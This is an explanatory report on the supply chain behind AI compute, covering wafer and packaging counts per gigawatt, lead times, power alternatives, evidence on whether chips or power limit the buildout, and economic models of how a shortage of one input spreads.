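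Yields are less certain, because manufacturers rarely publish them. Epoch AI gives 50–85% as typical for advanced logic, with large chips towards the lower end. The site would need 31,000 logic wafers at a 50% yield and 18,000 at 85%. According to 周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, TSMC now achieves a packaging yield above 98% on even larger packages, which would reduce all the component counts by about 3%. The example also gives all the server power to the AI racks. A real site needs some for storage and other equipment, so it would hold somewhat fewer chips.

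*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates from the investment firm Bernstein of about $35 billion per gigawatt and $5.9 million per rack, including $3.4 million for computing hardware. These imply about 5,900 racks per gigawatt, only 4% fewer than in the example. Nvidia gives a higher cost of $50–60 billion per gigawatt, which Bernstein thinks refers to future chips.

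TSMC would need about nine days to package the chips for one such site, and nearly six months for twenty, at the capacity analysts expect it to have at the end of 2026.

Patel has made a similar count for Rubin, the generation that follows Blackwell. He estimates that one gigawatt of server power takes 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. A site that draws one gigawatt in total would need about a fifth less, but that is still roughly twice as many logic wafers as in the B300 example. Part of the gap probably comes from Rubin's different design and from the processors and network chips in a rack, which the B300 example leaves out.

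He also estimates how many EUV machines this requires. The 3-nanometre wafers need 20 exposures each, or 1.1 million in all, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 590,000 exposures a year, so about three and a half machines, together costing $1.2 billion, can supply one gigawatt of chips each year. But ASML rates its current model at 230 wafers an hour, and if fabs could run it that fast in practice, little more than one machine would be enough.

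### How lead times grow with scale

A developer can add a small amount of compute quickly because someone else has already built the capacity. As the increase gets larger, it requires new buildings, then new power plants, and eventually new fabs. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate lists the main constraint at each level of compute investment by a single developer.

| Compute investment | Main constraint | Lead time |
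|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Substantially upgrading a fab | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |

Going from $30 million to $300 billion takes four tenfold increases. The lead time rises by four to five years over that range, so Epoch AI concludes that each tenfold increase adds about a year.

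Epoch AI thinks investors are more likely to pay for one expansion at a time and see what it earns before funding the next, because nobody knows how much revenue a far larger model would bring in. When Sam Altman of OpenAI sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. If developers expand in stages, longer lead times slow growth because investors wait longer for the results they need before approving the next stage. The effect would be small if developers ordered everything at once.

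Epoch AI started from an estimate that OpenAI had $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025 and that this was growing 2.2-fold each year. At that rate, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. Accounting for growing lead times, Epoch AI expects it in about 2035.

The delay is so long because it accumulates. Three 2.2-fold increases make roughly one tenfold increase, so each adds about a third of a year to the lead time of every later expansion. If the first expansion takes one year, the next four take about 1.3, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.4 years. On that schedule, OpenAI has about $770 billion of compute near the end of 2033 and passes $1 trillion about a year later. This simplified version of the calculation gives almost the same date.

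These dates apply to a developer's total compute. Epoch AI notes that training runs could keep growing fivefold each year for another one or two years if developers gave them a larger share of that total.

Epoch AI gives several reasons to doubt its own estimate. The AI company xAI built Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes up to two years. Other companies might build as quickly by spending more or by applying for permits before securing funding. A government could also speed up construction through a programme like the Manhattan Project. Better predictions of a model's economic value would let investors approve the next expansion before the last one was finished. Robots might eventually speed up construction too, though Epoch AI calls this very speculative.

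Colossus is better evidence of how quickly a company can prepare a building than of how quickly chip production can expand. xAI fitted out an idle appliance factory and bought chips that TSMC already had the capacity to make. A company that needed a new fab to make its chips could not have got its data centre running as quickly.

The size of the slowdown is also uncertain. Epoch AI's headline estimate is about a year for each tenfold increase, but elsewhere in the same article it treats eight months as the central figure and four as plausible. Epoch AI adds that it may have missed other bottlenecks, such as the time needed to train workers, which would make the slowdown worse.

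OpenAI has since grown faster than the calculation assumed. It was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the computing hardware for that would cost about $38 billion at Bernstein's prices. OpenAI would not reach that amount until the second half of 2026 in Epoch AI's extrapolation. The starting figure may have been too low, or lead times may not yet have begun to slow the company down. A forecaster can still use the idea that delays accumulate without relying on the year 2035.

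### Ways around a shortage of power

A data centre can run on electricity from almost any source, so a developer that cannot get a grid connection has several alternatives. Because of these alternatives, Patel thinks power will not limit American data centres for long. Most of them cost more than grid power, but electricity is a small part of the cost of AI compute.

Generating power from gas on site is the most common alternative to a grid connection. Besides large turbines, companies can use smaller turbines based on aircraft engines, piston engines like those in lorries, or fuel cells. The cloud company Nebius is running ship engines at a data centre for Microsoft in New Jersey. Patel counts about 16 manufacturers of gas-fired equipment and expects about half of the data-centre capacity added at the end of the decade to have on-site generation.

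The most efficient large gas plants cost about $1,500 per kilowatt. Patel thinks data centres can afford up to $3,500 for equipment that arrives sooner. For a one-gigawatt site, the difference is $2 billion, or about 6% of Bernstein's $35 billion estimate for the whole site. Smaller generators may also burn more fuel. Patel estimates that doubling the cost of power would raise the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 an hour to about $1.50. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* also puts power generation at a small share of a data centre's cost, about 7%, and argues that companies might easily find it worth paying twice as much for faster delivery.

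Batteries can free up capacity that the grid already has. Utilities build enough power plants to meet demand on the hottest days of the year, and Patel estimates that these peaks are 10–20% above the average. If batteries or small backup plants covered the peaks, the US grid of about a terawatt could in theory supply another 200 gigawatts to data centres. Regulators and utilities would have to agree on how to do this, which Patel admits is not easy.

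A data centre can achieve the same thing with less new equipment by agreeing to use less electricity when the grid is under strain, an arrangement called flexible load. If it shut down completely for 50 hours a year, it would lose about 0.6% of its annual computing time, far less than it would lose by opening a year late. Training can pause and resume from a saved copy, but customers would notice if their service stopped, so the operator would need to move that work elsewhere.

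Developers can also build in other regions. Patel says Texas has fewer permitting obstacles than many other places, and that construction is growing quickly in Australia, Malaysia, Indonesia and India. To attract workers to a remote site, developers need to provide temporary housing and pay higher wages. Sending chips abroad may require an export licence.

Patel's case is strong on cost but less certain on timing. He counts hundreds of gigawatts of orders for on-site generation, but manufacturers have yet to deliver much of it. Air-pollution permits can delay a gas plant, and every method needs electricians. A developer facing a shortage next month has fewer options than one planning two years ahead.

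### Why a missing fab is harder to replace

No comparable substitute for a leading-edge fab can be ready within a few months. Patel thinks Elon Musk, who wants to build an enormous fab, could probably put up a clean room in a year or two. Musk would then need EUV machines, which other customers are already waiting for, and a manufacturing process that TSMC has spent decades developing. In October TSMC said it was discussing the project with him, but insisted on running any fab they shared.

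Older fabs could make AI chips, but the chips would be worse. Nvidia's A100, from the 7-nanometre generation, performs 312 trillion operations a second in a common number format, while Rubin performs about 5,000 trillion. Better design accounts for part of the improvement, so a new chip made in an old fab would beat the A100. But it would need more power and cost more than a chip from a newer fab to do the same work. Patel thinks companies might use such chips if they became desperate enough for compute.

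Memory is no easier to replace. An AI chip could use ordinary memory, which requires fewer wafers per gigabyte, but the chip would run much more slowly. Chipmakers also cannot quickly convert a logic fab to make memory, because making memory requires different machines.

TSMC can raise output somewhat without a new fab. It is converting some of its 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production, and it has postponed maintenance to run its lines beyond their planned capacity. These measures add relatively little, and Patel says TSMC told customers who asked late for more wafers that it might be able to supply 5–10% extra in 2026. Data centres with spare power can also get more from the chips they have. Patel estimates that doubling the power of each chip might improve its performance by 20%, if there is enough cooling.

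Paying more therefore solves a power shortage sooner than a chip shortage. A company that outbids phone makers for TSMC's wafers gets more chips but does not increase the number of wafers TSMC can make.

### Announced capacity and installed capacity

Forecasters often count announced capacity as though companies had already installed it. Patel's interviewer did something similar when he asked about the roughly $600 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026. That sum would rent nearly 50 gigawatts for a year, but Patel expected the United States to add about 20 in 2026. Much of the money was for later years, including turbine deposits and buildings that would open in 2027. Construction also costs far more than a year's rent. At $35–50 billion per gigawatt, $600 billion would build only 12 to 17 gigawatts.

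The error becomes clear when a forecast requires more chips than fabs can make. Epoch AI's estimates imply that TSMC produced about 1.3 million 3-nanometre wafers in 2025. At Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that would be enough for at most about 23 gigawatts of Rubin servers, even if Apple and every other customer received nothing. Altman has said he wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030. That would take about 2.9 million wafers a year, more than twice TSMC's 2025 output of 3-nanometre wafers.

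Completion dates and announced capacity can also mislead. TSMC has finished the building for its second Arizona fab, but the fab will not make chips in volume until 2027. A large data centre may open its first hall while most of the campus is still under construction, yet headlines usually give the capacity of the whole project. The developer, the cloud company and the chip supplier can also each announce the same site, so adding their figures together may count it three times.

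Even "one gigawatt" can refer to the power used by the servers, the power used by the whole site or the maximum output of its generators. If it refers to the whole site, only about 800 megawatts reach the servers, as in the example above. A gigawatt of turbines supports even less, because generators need spare capacity for maintenance and breakdowns. The most reliable figures are for capacity already in use, such as those OpenAI has disclosed for past years.

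## How to tell which input limits the buildout

The buildout can go no faster than its most limiting input allows. Suppose, hypothetically, that suppliers can provide enough logic for 12 million AI chips a year, packaging for 11 million and HBM for 10 million. Only 10 million chips can be finished that year. Supplying 10% more HBM would raise output to 11 million, while supplying 10% more logic would not raise it at all.

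The damage a disruption does also depends on which input is limiting. In the example, a fire that destroyed 10% of HBM production would reduce output by a million chips. If it destroyed 10% of packaging capacity instead, the remaining capacity would be enough for 9.9 million chips, so output would fall by only 100,000.

Nobody publishes figures that show directly which input limits the buildout, so forecasters have to infer it from prices, full factories, refused orders, idle parts and AI's share of each input's supply.

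### Prices and rents

A sharp price rise shows that buyers want more than suppliers can offer. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, a common type of ordinary memory, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead, so this price measures their shortage only indirectly. Memory makers have moved production to HBM, which leaves less ordinary memory for other buyers.

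Analysts also follow the cost of renting AI chips. An old chip normally gets cheaper to rent as newer ones arrive, but H100 rents rose in 2026. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) cites data from Ornn, a platform for trading computing time, that put the H100 at $3.28 an hour on 7 September, 22% more than a month earlier. Companies that could not get enough newer chips had reportedly turned to old ones. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports, also from Ornn's data, that rents rose 35% for the H100, 160% for the newer H200 and 120% for the B200, a Blackwell chip, in the year to late October. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, published the comparison.

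These figures, including the growth rates, depend heavily on the index. In mid-October, H100 transactions averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised rate came from only 36 listings, and an owner can advertise a price that nobody pays. For the B200, another data firm, Silicon Data, reported a rate of about $4.40 an hour in January. A 120% rise would bring that to about $9.70, but Ornn reported $6.75 in September. B200 rents may have jumped in the autumn, but the two indexes probably also started from different levels.

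High rents for H100s, even when measured accurately, show that working compute is scarce but not whether chips or power are short. The rent covers the chip, the building and the electricity together, so a shortage of any of them can raise it.

Prices can also understate a shortage. CNAS reports that TSMC reserves capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even if they pay less. AI companies may then be unable to buy more wafers even though the price looks moderate.

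### Full factories and refused orders

A factory with no spare capacity cannot produce more until it expands, even if buyers offer a higher price. According to CNAS, TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were about 70% full in early 2025 and have been near or above 100% since late that year. Customers have also reserved its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028. But several inputs can sell out at once, and customers can cancel reservations if their plans change.

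A refused order is stronger evidence because a buyer with money asked for more and did not get it. Maruccia's *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* reports that TSMC turned down Nvidia and Broadcom, citing unnamed sources who spoke to The Information. Refusals can still exaggerate a shortage, because customers who expect to receive only part of an order ask for more than they need.

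This is called double ordering. After the COVID-19 pandemic, chipmakers expanded to meet such orders, then found that much of the demand was not real. In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said demand for advanced chips was about three times what the company could produce. If every customer had ordered twice what it needed, real demand would have been 1.5 times capacity. TSMC would still have been short, but if it had tripled its capacity, half of it would have been idle.

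TSMC tries to avoid this by asking its customers' customers, mainly cloud companies, what they plan to build. It now also sends staff to check the construction and power supply of American data centres, according to 张. Wei said in October that their reports so far were good.

Buyers are less likely to exaggerate when they have to pay immediately. The chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese maker of memory products, said in November that suppliers were not delivering enough under its contracts. It was buying the rest on the open market for 30–50% more. A buyer might pay that much to stockpile before prices rise further, but it would be an expensive way to hoard.

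Forecasters can also watch what happens when capacity becomes free. In March 2026, uncertainty over export rules stalled sales of the H200 to China. CNAS reports that Nvidia moved the H200's TSMC capacity to its newer Rubin chips, which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had already ordered. Other buyers were evidently waiting for the capacity.

### Parts waiting for other parts

The most direct test is to see which inputs sit unused while waiting for another, since companies rarely want to leave such expensive equipment idle. If AI chips are sitting in warehouses, their owners probably lack buildings or power. If data centres have electricity but no servers, chips are the more likely limit.

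Good figures on idle chips are hard to find. In October, the Saudi newspaper Okaz, drawing on a Morgan Stanley analysis, described a gap between the number of chips sold and the power available to run them, but it gave no count of idle chips. Some delay between delivery and use is normal even without a power shortage, because cloud companies can take months to install new chips.

TSMC reported inventory equal to 87 days of sales at cost at the end of June 2026 (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026) and 82 days at the end of September. A stockpile of finished logic chips waiting for memory or packaging would tend to raise this figure. The fall is only weak evidence against such a stockpile, because the figure covers all of TSMC's products and its customers hold their own stocks.

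Power can be scarce even when no chips sit idle. CNAS points out that a company expecting to run short of power will order fewer chips. Chipmakers then have less reason to expand, so a power shortage in one year can contribute to a chip shortage a few years later.

### AI's share of each supply

When AI companies use only a small part of a supply, they can get more by outbidding other customers. When they already use nearly all of it, they have to wait for new capacity. If they could take the whole supply, the most they could produce without new capacity would be:

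largest possible output = present output ÷ AI's present share

Epoch AI estimated these shares for the four leading American designers of AI chips: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports SemiAnalysis's estimates for TSMC's 3-nanometre process. The last column follows from the formula.

| Part | AI's share | Growth possible by outbidding everyone else |
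|---|---|---|
| All leading-edge logic, 2024–2025 | About 11% | Ninefold |
| Advanced packaging, late 2025 | About 80–85% | 18–25% |
| HBM, second half of 2025 | Nearly all | Almost none |
| 3-nanometre logic, 2026 | Just under 60% | About 70% |
| 3-nanometre logic, 2027 (projection) | 86% | 16% |

In 2024 and 2025, the four designers could have doubled their supply of logic by taking one wafer in eight from other customers, such as phone makers. Doubling their supply of HBM, however, would have required memory makers to double HBM production. Epoch AI therefore considers logic a softer limit than packaging or HBM in those years, even though the logic factories were busy.

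The move to 3 nanometres removes most of this slack. Nvidia's Rubin and the latest chips from Google, Amazon and AMD all use this process, so they compete for the same production lines. The rise from 11% to nearly 60% overstates the change, because Epoch AI counts four companies across all leading-edge processes, while SemiAnalysis counts all AI-related wafers on one process. But a company can't move a finished design to another process without redesigning it, so SemiAnalysis's count is more useful for these chips.

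Phone makers still have some 3-nanometre wafers that AI companies could take. SemiAnalysis estimates that a quarter of them would be enough for about 700,000 Rubin chips or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7. Expensive memory is already reducing phone sales and freeing some wafers. But the additional AI chips would also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has no comparable reserve.

A share can rise for reasons other than a shortage. In December 2024, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers before new American export controls took effect. The controls then closed most of that market, so the American designers' share would have risen even if memory had been plentiful. Better evidence of a shortage is that all three memory makers had sold nearly everything they could produce and customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

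A component's share of spending is a weaker guide to whether it is the binding limit. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was the largest component cost in both 2024 and 2025, but packaging was the tighter limit in 2024. The four designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. HBM grew from roughly half of their component costs at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025, partly because each chip now carries more memory. Nvidia's B300, for example, has about twice as much as the H200.

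### What sellers have to gain

Suppliers know their own order books better than outsiders do, but they also benefit from what investors and customers believe about a shortage. In January 2026, TSMC's C.C. Wei said that "the bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption". Scarcity gives TSMC more bargaining power, and *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply chain sources who said the company had become increasingly open about that power. TSMC also has a reason to reassure investors who fear that its chips will sit unused for lack of electricity.

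Companies that sell data centre space or power equipment have the opposite incentive. Buyers have incentives too. Elon Musk has asked TSMC, Samsung and Micron to build more fabs faster, and if they built too many, he would pay less for chips. All of these statements are still some evidence, but a shortage reported by two suppliers of the same part is weaker evidence than one reported by both a supplier and a customer.

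### The sequence since 2023

The tightest input has changed about once a year. CNAS identifies it as packaging in 2023 and power in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI, which looks only at chip components, finds that packaging was the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, followed by HBM.

| Period | Tightest part of the chip | Outside the chip |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Packaging | No clear shortage of power |
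| Late 2024 to early 2025 | Packaging: four designers used nearly all of TSMC's capacity | Power was the most common limit |
| Rest of 2025 | HBM: the same designers came to use nearly all of it | Power was still short for many companies |
| 2026 | HBM and 3-nanometre logic | Power is short in some regions and companies |

The two accounts are compatible, since in early 2025 packaging could limit how many chips Nvidia sold while power limited how quickly some of its customers could use them. Epoch AI's component data cannot show which mattered more, because they leave out data centres and electricity. CNAS's judgement about power in 2024 and 2025 is based on a study of the United States, so it may not hold worldwide.

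An input can limit the buildout even while its supply grows quickly. Despite these shortages, companies installed far more new compute in 2025 than in 2024, but less than they wanted.

Packaging eased first because TSMC can expand it faster than anyone can build fabs for HBM and logic, so the 2026 shortages of HBM and logic will probably last longer. Packaging is still not plentiful. CNAS cites reports that limited packaging supply led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million.

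### Chips or power in 2026

CNAS concluded in May 2026 that chip production was becoming the main limit and would probably remain so for at least a year. In June, the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES published the opposite view in *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers* (Yu, 2026). In February, the market research firm Dell'Oro Group had also described power as an increasingly binding limit, according to *AI data center spend to hit $80bn by 2030* (RCR Wireless, 2026).

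The two sides disagree partly because they measure different things. CNAS examines what limits the total compute that AI companies can add, while much of the writing on power is about where and how soon a data centre can open. A power shortage in one country may send chips to another without reducing the number installed worldwide, but a chip shortage reduces that number.

Companies also differ. Microsoft named energy as its main concern in late 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in February 2026 that the bottleneck was chips "again", and in March the company's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said it was memory. An invented example shows how two companies can both be right:

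| | Chips available | Chips it can power | Chips running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 60,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Company B | 80,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Both together | 140,000 | 150,000 | 110,000 |

Company A is short of chips and Company B is short of power, so more chips for A or more power for B would increase the total number of chips running. If B could sell its 30,000 spare chips to A, or install them in A's buildings, all 140,000 would run and only the supply of chips would limit the total. Rental agreements make this easier, but contracts, export rules and distance can hinder it.

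The largest cloud companies may have more electricity than most because they started early. On TSMC's January earnings call, Wei said these companies had told him they planned their electricity five or six years ahead, according to Statementdog's transcript, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. A company that entered the market in 2024 could not have done that. The large companies buy so many chips that their electricity supply affects the worldwide buildout much more than a smaller company's wait for a grid connection does.

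Regions differ just as much. NTT Data, which operates data centres, gives Europe the highest score for infrastructure stress because of its regulation, local approval processes and limited electricity. It expects less strain in Asia-Pacific overall (Help Net Security, *Power shortages could slow AI data center expansion*, 2026). But Taiwan is having trouble supplying power to new data centres, and *AI data centers face mounting power hurdles as Taiwan grid strain deepens* (Liu, 2026) lists grids, permits and green-energy rules among the causes.

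Some of the power shortage depends on what companies are willing to accept. Yu writes that the question at two industry events in Taipei was whether electricity could arrive on time, be clean and support carbon-free operation around the clock. By October, cloud companies were increasingly putting speed ahead of cost and lower emissions, according to *AI data-center expansion shifts focus to time-to-power* (Huang, 2026). A company that accepts gas power can open a data centre sooner, but no similar concession would get it more HBM. In February, Dell'Oro raised its forecast for data centre equipment despite the lack of power, because operators were finding ways to bring capacity online.

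The evidence suggests that chips are the limit worldwide in 2026. Suppliers have refused orders, 3-nanometre lines are full, and memory suppliers cannot fulfil their contracts. There is strong evidence that power is the limit for particular places and companies, but there is no good count of AI chips waiting for electricity. A large and growing number of these idle chips would be a reason to reconsider whether chips are the global limit. It is less clear whether HBM or logic is in shorter supply, and the answer may differ between chip designers.

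### Expected relief, as of late 2026

The most recent forecasts disagree by several years, especially for memory.

| Input | Latest position | Expected change | Who expects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | November: suppliers are not delivering all the memory promised in contracts | Worst until mid-2027, balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest | Team Group |
| Memory | October: long-term agreements cover over half of SK Hynix's 2027 and 2028 capacity | Shortage lasts until 2030 | SK Hynix |
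| Memory | New fabs under construction | Volume production in late 2027 or 2028 | Willy Shih, Harvard Business School |
| Advanced logic | October: the gap between supply and demand is still large | Supply meets demand in 2027 | Wei, speaking in April |
| 3-nanometre logic | Lines full in 2026 | Supply stays short until at least early 2028 | SemiAnalysis, writing in March |
| Packaging | October: demand for CoWoS is strong | Enough capacity for customers, with no date | TSMC |
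| Power | October: cloud companies give priority to speed | Shortage widens from 2028 | TrendForce, a market research firm |

Herbst reports all three memory forecasts. Team Group and SK Hynix are profiting from the shortage, which gives them a reason to predict a long one. Shih, who doesn't sell memory, warns that earlier booms ended once new factories opened. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises the risk of overcapacity. The new fabs make some relief plausible from late 2027, but growing AI demand could absorb their output.

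Wei's April forecast for logic now looks optimistic. In October he said demand still far exceeded supply, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產*, a Taiwanese news report. TSMC expects to more than double its annual 2-nanometre capacity in 2027, which could help if phone makers move to that process and free up 3-nanometre wafers. Most of its new 3-nanometre fabs will open too late to help much before 2028. In July, TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion, but by October it acknowledged that manufacturing equipment was in tight supply.

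TSMC was still short of packaging capacity in July and said that rival packaging companies would help it sell more wafers, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* reports that TSMC's finance chief promised in October to ensure sufficient CoWoS packaging capacity. The promise came without a date, so it is weak evidence that the shortage is nearly over. If HBM and logic both become easier to get, packaging could become the limit again.

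Power may limit the buildout more as chips become easier to get. TrendForce expects data centres of all kinds to need 490.7 gigawatts in 2030, while grids will have only 222.6 gigawatts for them after meeting all other demand, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI伺服器吃電加速*. The real shortage should be smaller than the 268-gigawatt difference because companies will generate some of their own power. In the United States, TrendForce thinks on-site generation and existing sites can cover the need until 2028. After that, delays in connecting to the grid will matter more.

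The limiting input could therefore change from chips to power around 2028, just as new fabs increase the supply of logic and memory. Losing a month of chip production in 2027 would probably reduce installed compute by nearly that month's output. In 2029, the loss of working compute could be smaller, because some of the lost chips might otherwise have sat idle for months for lack of electricity.

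## How a shortage of one part spreads through the supply chain

Each design of AI chip needs its parts in nearly fixed amounts. Nvidia's B300 carries two pieces of logic and eight stacks of HBM, and extra logic cannot stand in for a missing stack. When inputs combine in this way, the scarcest one sets output:

output = the smallest value of (supply of a part ÷ amount needed per chip)

Economists call this a Leontief relationship, after the economist Wassily Leontief. The table applies it to one month of production, using invented supplies.

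| Part | Needed per chip | Monthly supply | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 2 pieces | 2.4 million pieces | 1.2 million chips |
| HBM | 8 stacks | 6.4 million stacks | 800,000 chips |
| Advanced packaging | 1 package | 1 million packages | 1 million chips |

The manufacturer can finish 800,000 chips. If it loses 30% of its logic, it still has enough for 840,000, so output does not change. If it loses 10% of its HBM, output falls by 10%, to 720,000. It would have to lose 40% of its logic for output to fall by the same amount.

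Two disruptions at once can reduce output by less than the sum of their separate effects. If the manufacturer lost 10% of its HBM and 40% of its logic in the same month, it would still finish 720,000 chips, because the remaining supply of each part is enough for that many. Adding the separate losses would give a forecast of 640,000. A loss that doesn't reduce output still uses up spare supply. After losing 30% of its logic, the manufacturer has only 5% more than it needs, so another accident at a logic factory could reduce output.

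### How easily one input can replace another

Buyers can usually replace a scarce input to some degree, for example by designing a chip with less memory. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by 1%. If HBM became 10% more expensive relative to logic, and designers responded by using 2% less HBM per unit of logic, the elasticity would be 0.2. The minimum rule is the extreme case in which the elasticity is zero and buyers cannot substitute at all.

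When one input becomes scarce and the supply of the others stays the same, a standard formula gives the remaining output as a fraction of normal:

output = [s × x^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − s)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity, s is the scarce input's normal share of costs, and x is the fraction of its supply that remains. When σ = 1, the formula becomes x^s. The table shows the results for an input that makes up 10% of costs, with no initial slack.

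| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if 10% of the input disappears | Output lost if half of it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.2 | 1.3% | 20% |
| 0.03 | 4.1% | 46% |
| 0 | 10% | 50% |

A small loss does little damage whether an input's elasticity is 0.2 or 1, but a large loss does three times as much damage at 0.2 as at 1. An industry that has coped well with minor shortages of a material may therefore cope badly with a major one.

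Losing some of an input also reduces output by more than gaining the same amount raises it. At an elasticity of 0.2, halving the input reduces output by 20%, but increasing it by half raises output by only about 2%.

### Hulten's theorem and large shocks

Economists have long used a shortcut that avoids elasticities altogether. In 1978 Charles Hulten proved that, in an efficient economy, a small change in one producer's productivity affects total output in proportion to the producer's size:

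% change in total output ≈ producer's sales as a share of GDP × % change in its productivity

For a single product such as an AI chip, a small shortage of a part reduces output in proportion to the part's share of costs. If substrates made up 2% of a chip's cost, losing 1% of them would reduce output by about 0.02%. This is because buyers keep buying a part until the last unit is worth only what they pay for it, so losing that unit costs them roughly its price.

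Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, show why Hulten's theorem can be badly wrong for large shocks. They compare Walmart with electricity production, which each have sales equal to about 4% of American GDP. The theorem implies that equal shocks to the two would do equal harm. But a large shock to electricity would do more harm, because factories without power have to stop, while Walmart's customers can shop elsewhere.

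Hulten's theorem fails because an input's share of spending changes as the input becomes scarce. If buyers can't easily replace it, its price rises by a larger percentage than its quantity falls. Its share of spending then grows, and each further 1% lost reduces output more than the one before. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, the theorem gives a loss of 0.23% of world output. Baqaee and Farhi estimate 0.61% after allowing for the rise in oil's share of spending. Their correction uses roughly the average of the shares before and after the shock, so these figures imply that oil's share about quadrupled.

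Cost shares from before the shortage would also understate the harm from losing more memory now, because the price of one common memory chip rose more than fivefold in the year to September 2026.

Baqaee and Farhi also point out that it matters whether a shock hits one firm or a whole industry. Firms in the same industry often make similar things, so customers can switch between them, but customers can rarely replace one industry's products with another's. If a company that assembles servers shut down, its rivals could take over much of the work. TSMC has almost no rivals in making the most advanced chips, so losing it would be much more like losing a whole industry.

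The damage from a shortage also depends on whether labour and equipment can move to where they are needed, which is easier over years than over weeks. Chip factories are especially inflexible, since a logic fab cannot quickly start making memory.

Cost shares can also be misleading for chips. Hulten's theorem assumes that prices reflect what buyers would pay for one more unit, but TSMC reserves some capacity for long-standing customers that pay less. A wafer can therefore be worth far more to an AI company than it costs, so even a small loss of wafers could do more harm than we would estimate from TSMC's prices.

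### Evidence from natural disasters

Hurricanes and earthquakes let economists test how far firms can replace missing inputs, because which suppliers they hit is unrelated to business. In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) studied 41 major American disasters between 1978 and 2013 that each did more than $1 billion of damage and lasted less than 30 days.

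American companies have to name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales, so the researchers could link suppliers to 2,051 customers. They left out pairs with headquarters within 300 miles of each other, so that the same storm would rarely strike both. They then compared the sales growth of customers whose suppliers were in a disaster area with that of other firms.

The affected customers' growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, compared with an average of about 10%. The suppliers' growth had fallen by 3.3 to 4.5 points in the three quarters after a disaster, so customers' growth fell by more than half as much. The average supplier accounted for only about 2.5% of its customer's cost of goods sold. If the damage had been proportional to cost, customers' growth would have fallen by about a tenth of a point, so the result is much closer to the minimum rule.

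Most of the effect came from suppliers that were hard to replace. Barrot and Sauvagnat put a supplier in this group if it made specialised goods, spent heavily on research or held many patents. A disaster at such a supplier reduced its customers' growth by 3 to 5 percentage points, while a disaster at any other supplier had a small effect that was usually not statistically distinguishable from zero. The makers of leading-edge logic and HBM would probably meet all three criteria.

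The loss in customers' sales was largest about a year after the disaster, and sales did not later rise above their normal path to make up for it. Across the sample, each dollar of sales that suppliers lost was associated with $2.40 of lost sales at their customers. These estimates are rough because the study located each supplier by its headquarters, where on average only 60% of its staff worked. But that error would tend to hide an effect rather than create one.

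The earthquake and tsunami that struck north-eastern Japan in March 2011 provided a larger test. In *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2019) linked American trade records to international corporate directories to identify the American branches of Japanese multinationals, which rely heavily on parts from Japan. The branches' output fell by roughly the same percentage as their imports, close to what the minimum rule predicts.

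In an earlier version of the study, Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015) estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.2 between the different materials these branches used. The elasticity between materials as a whole and the combination of labour and equipment was only 0.03, so extra workers could do almost nothing to make up for missing parts. Other American firms that used Japanese inputs could substitute between materials somewhat more easily, with elasticities of 0.42 to 0.62.

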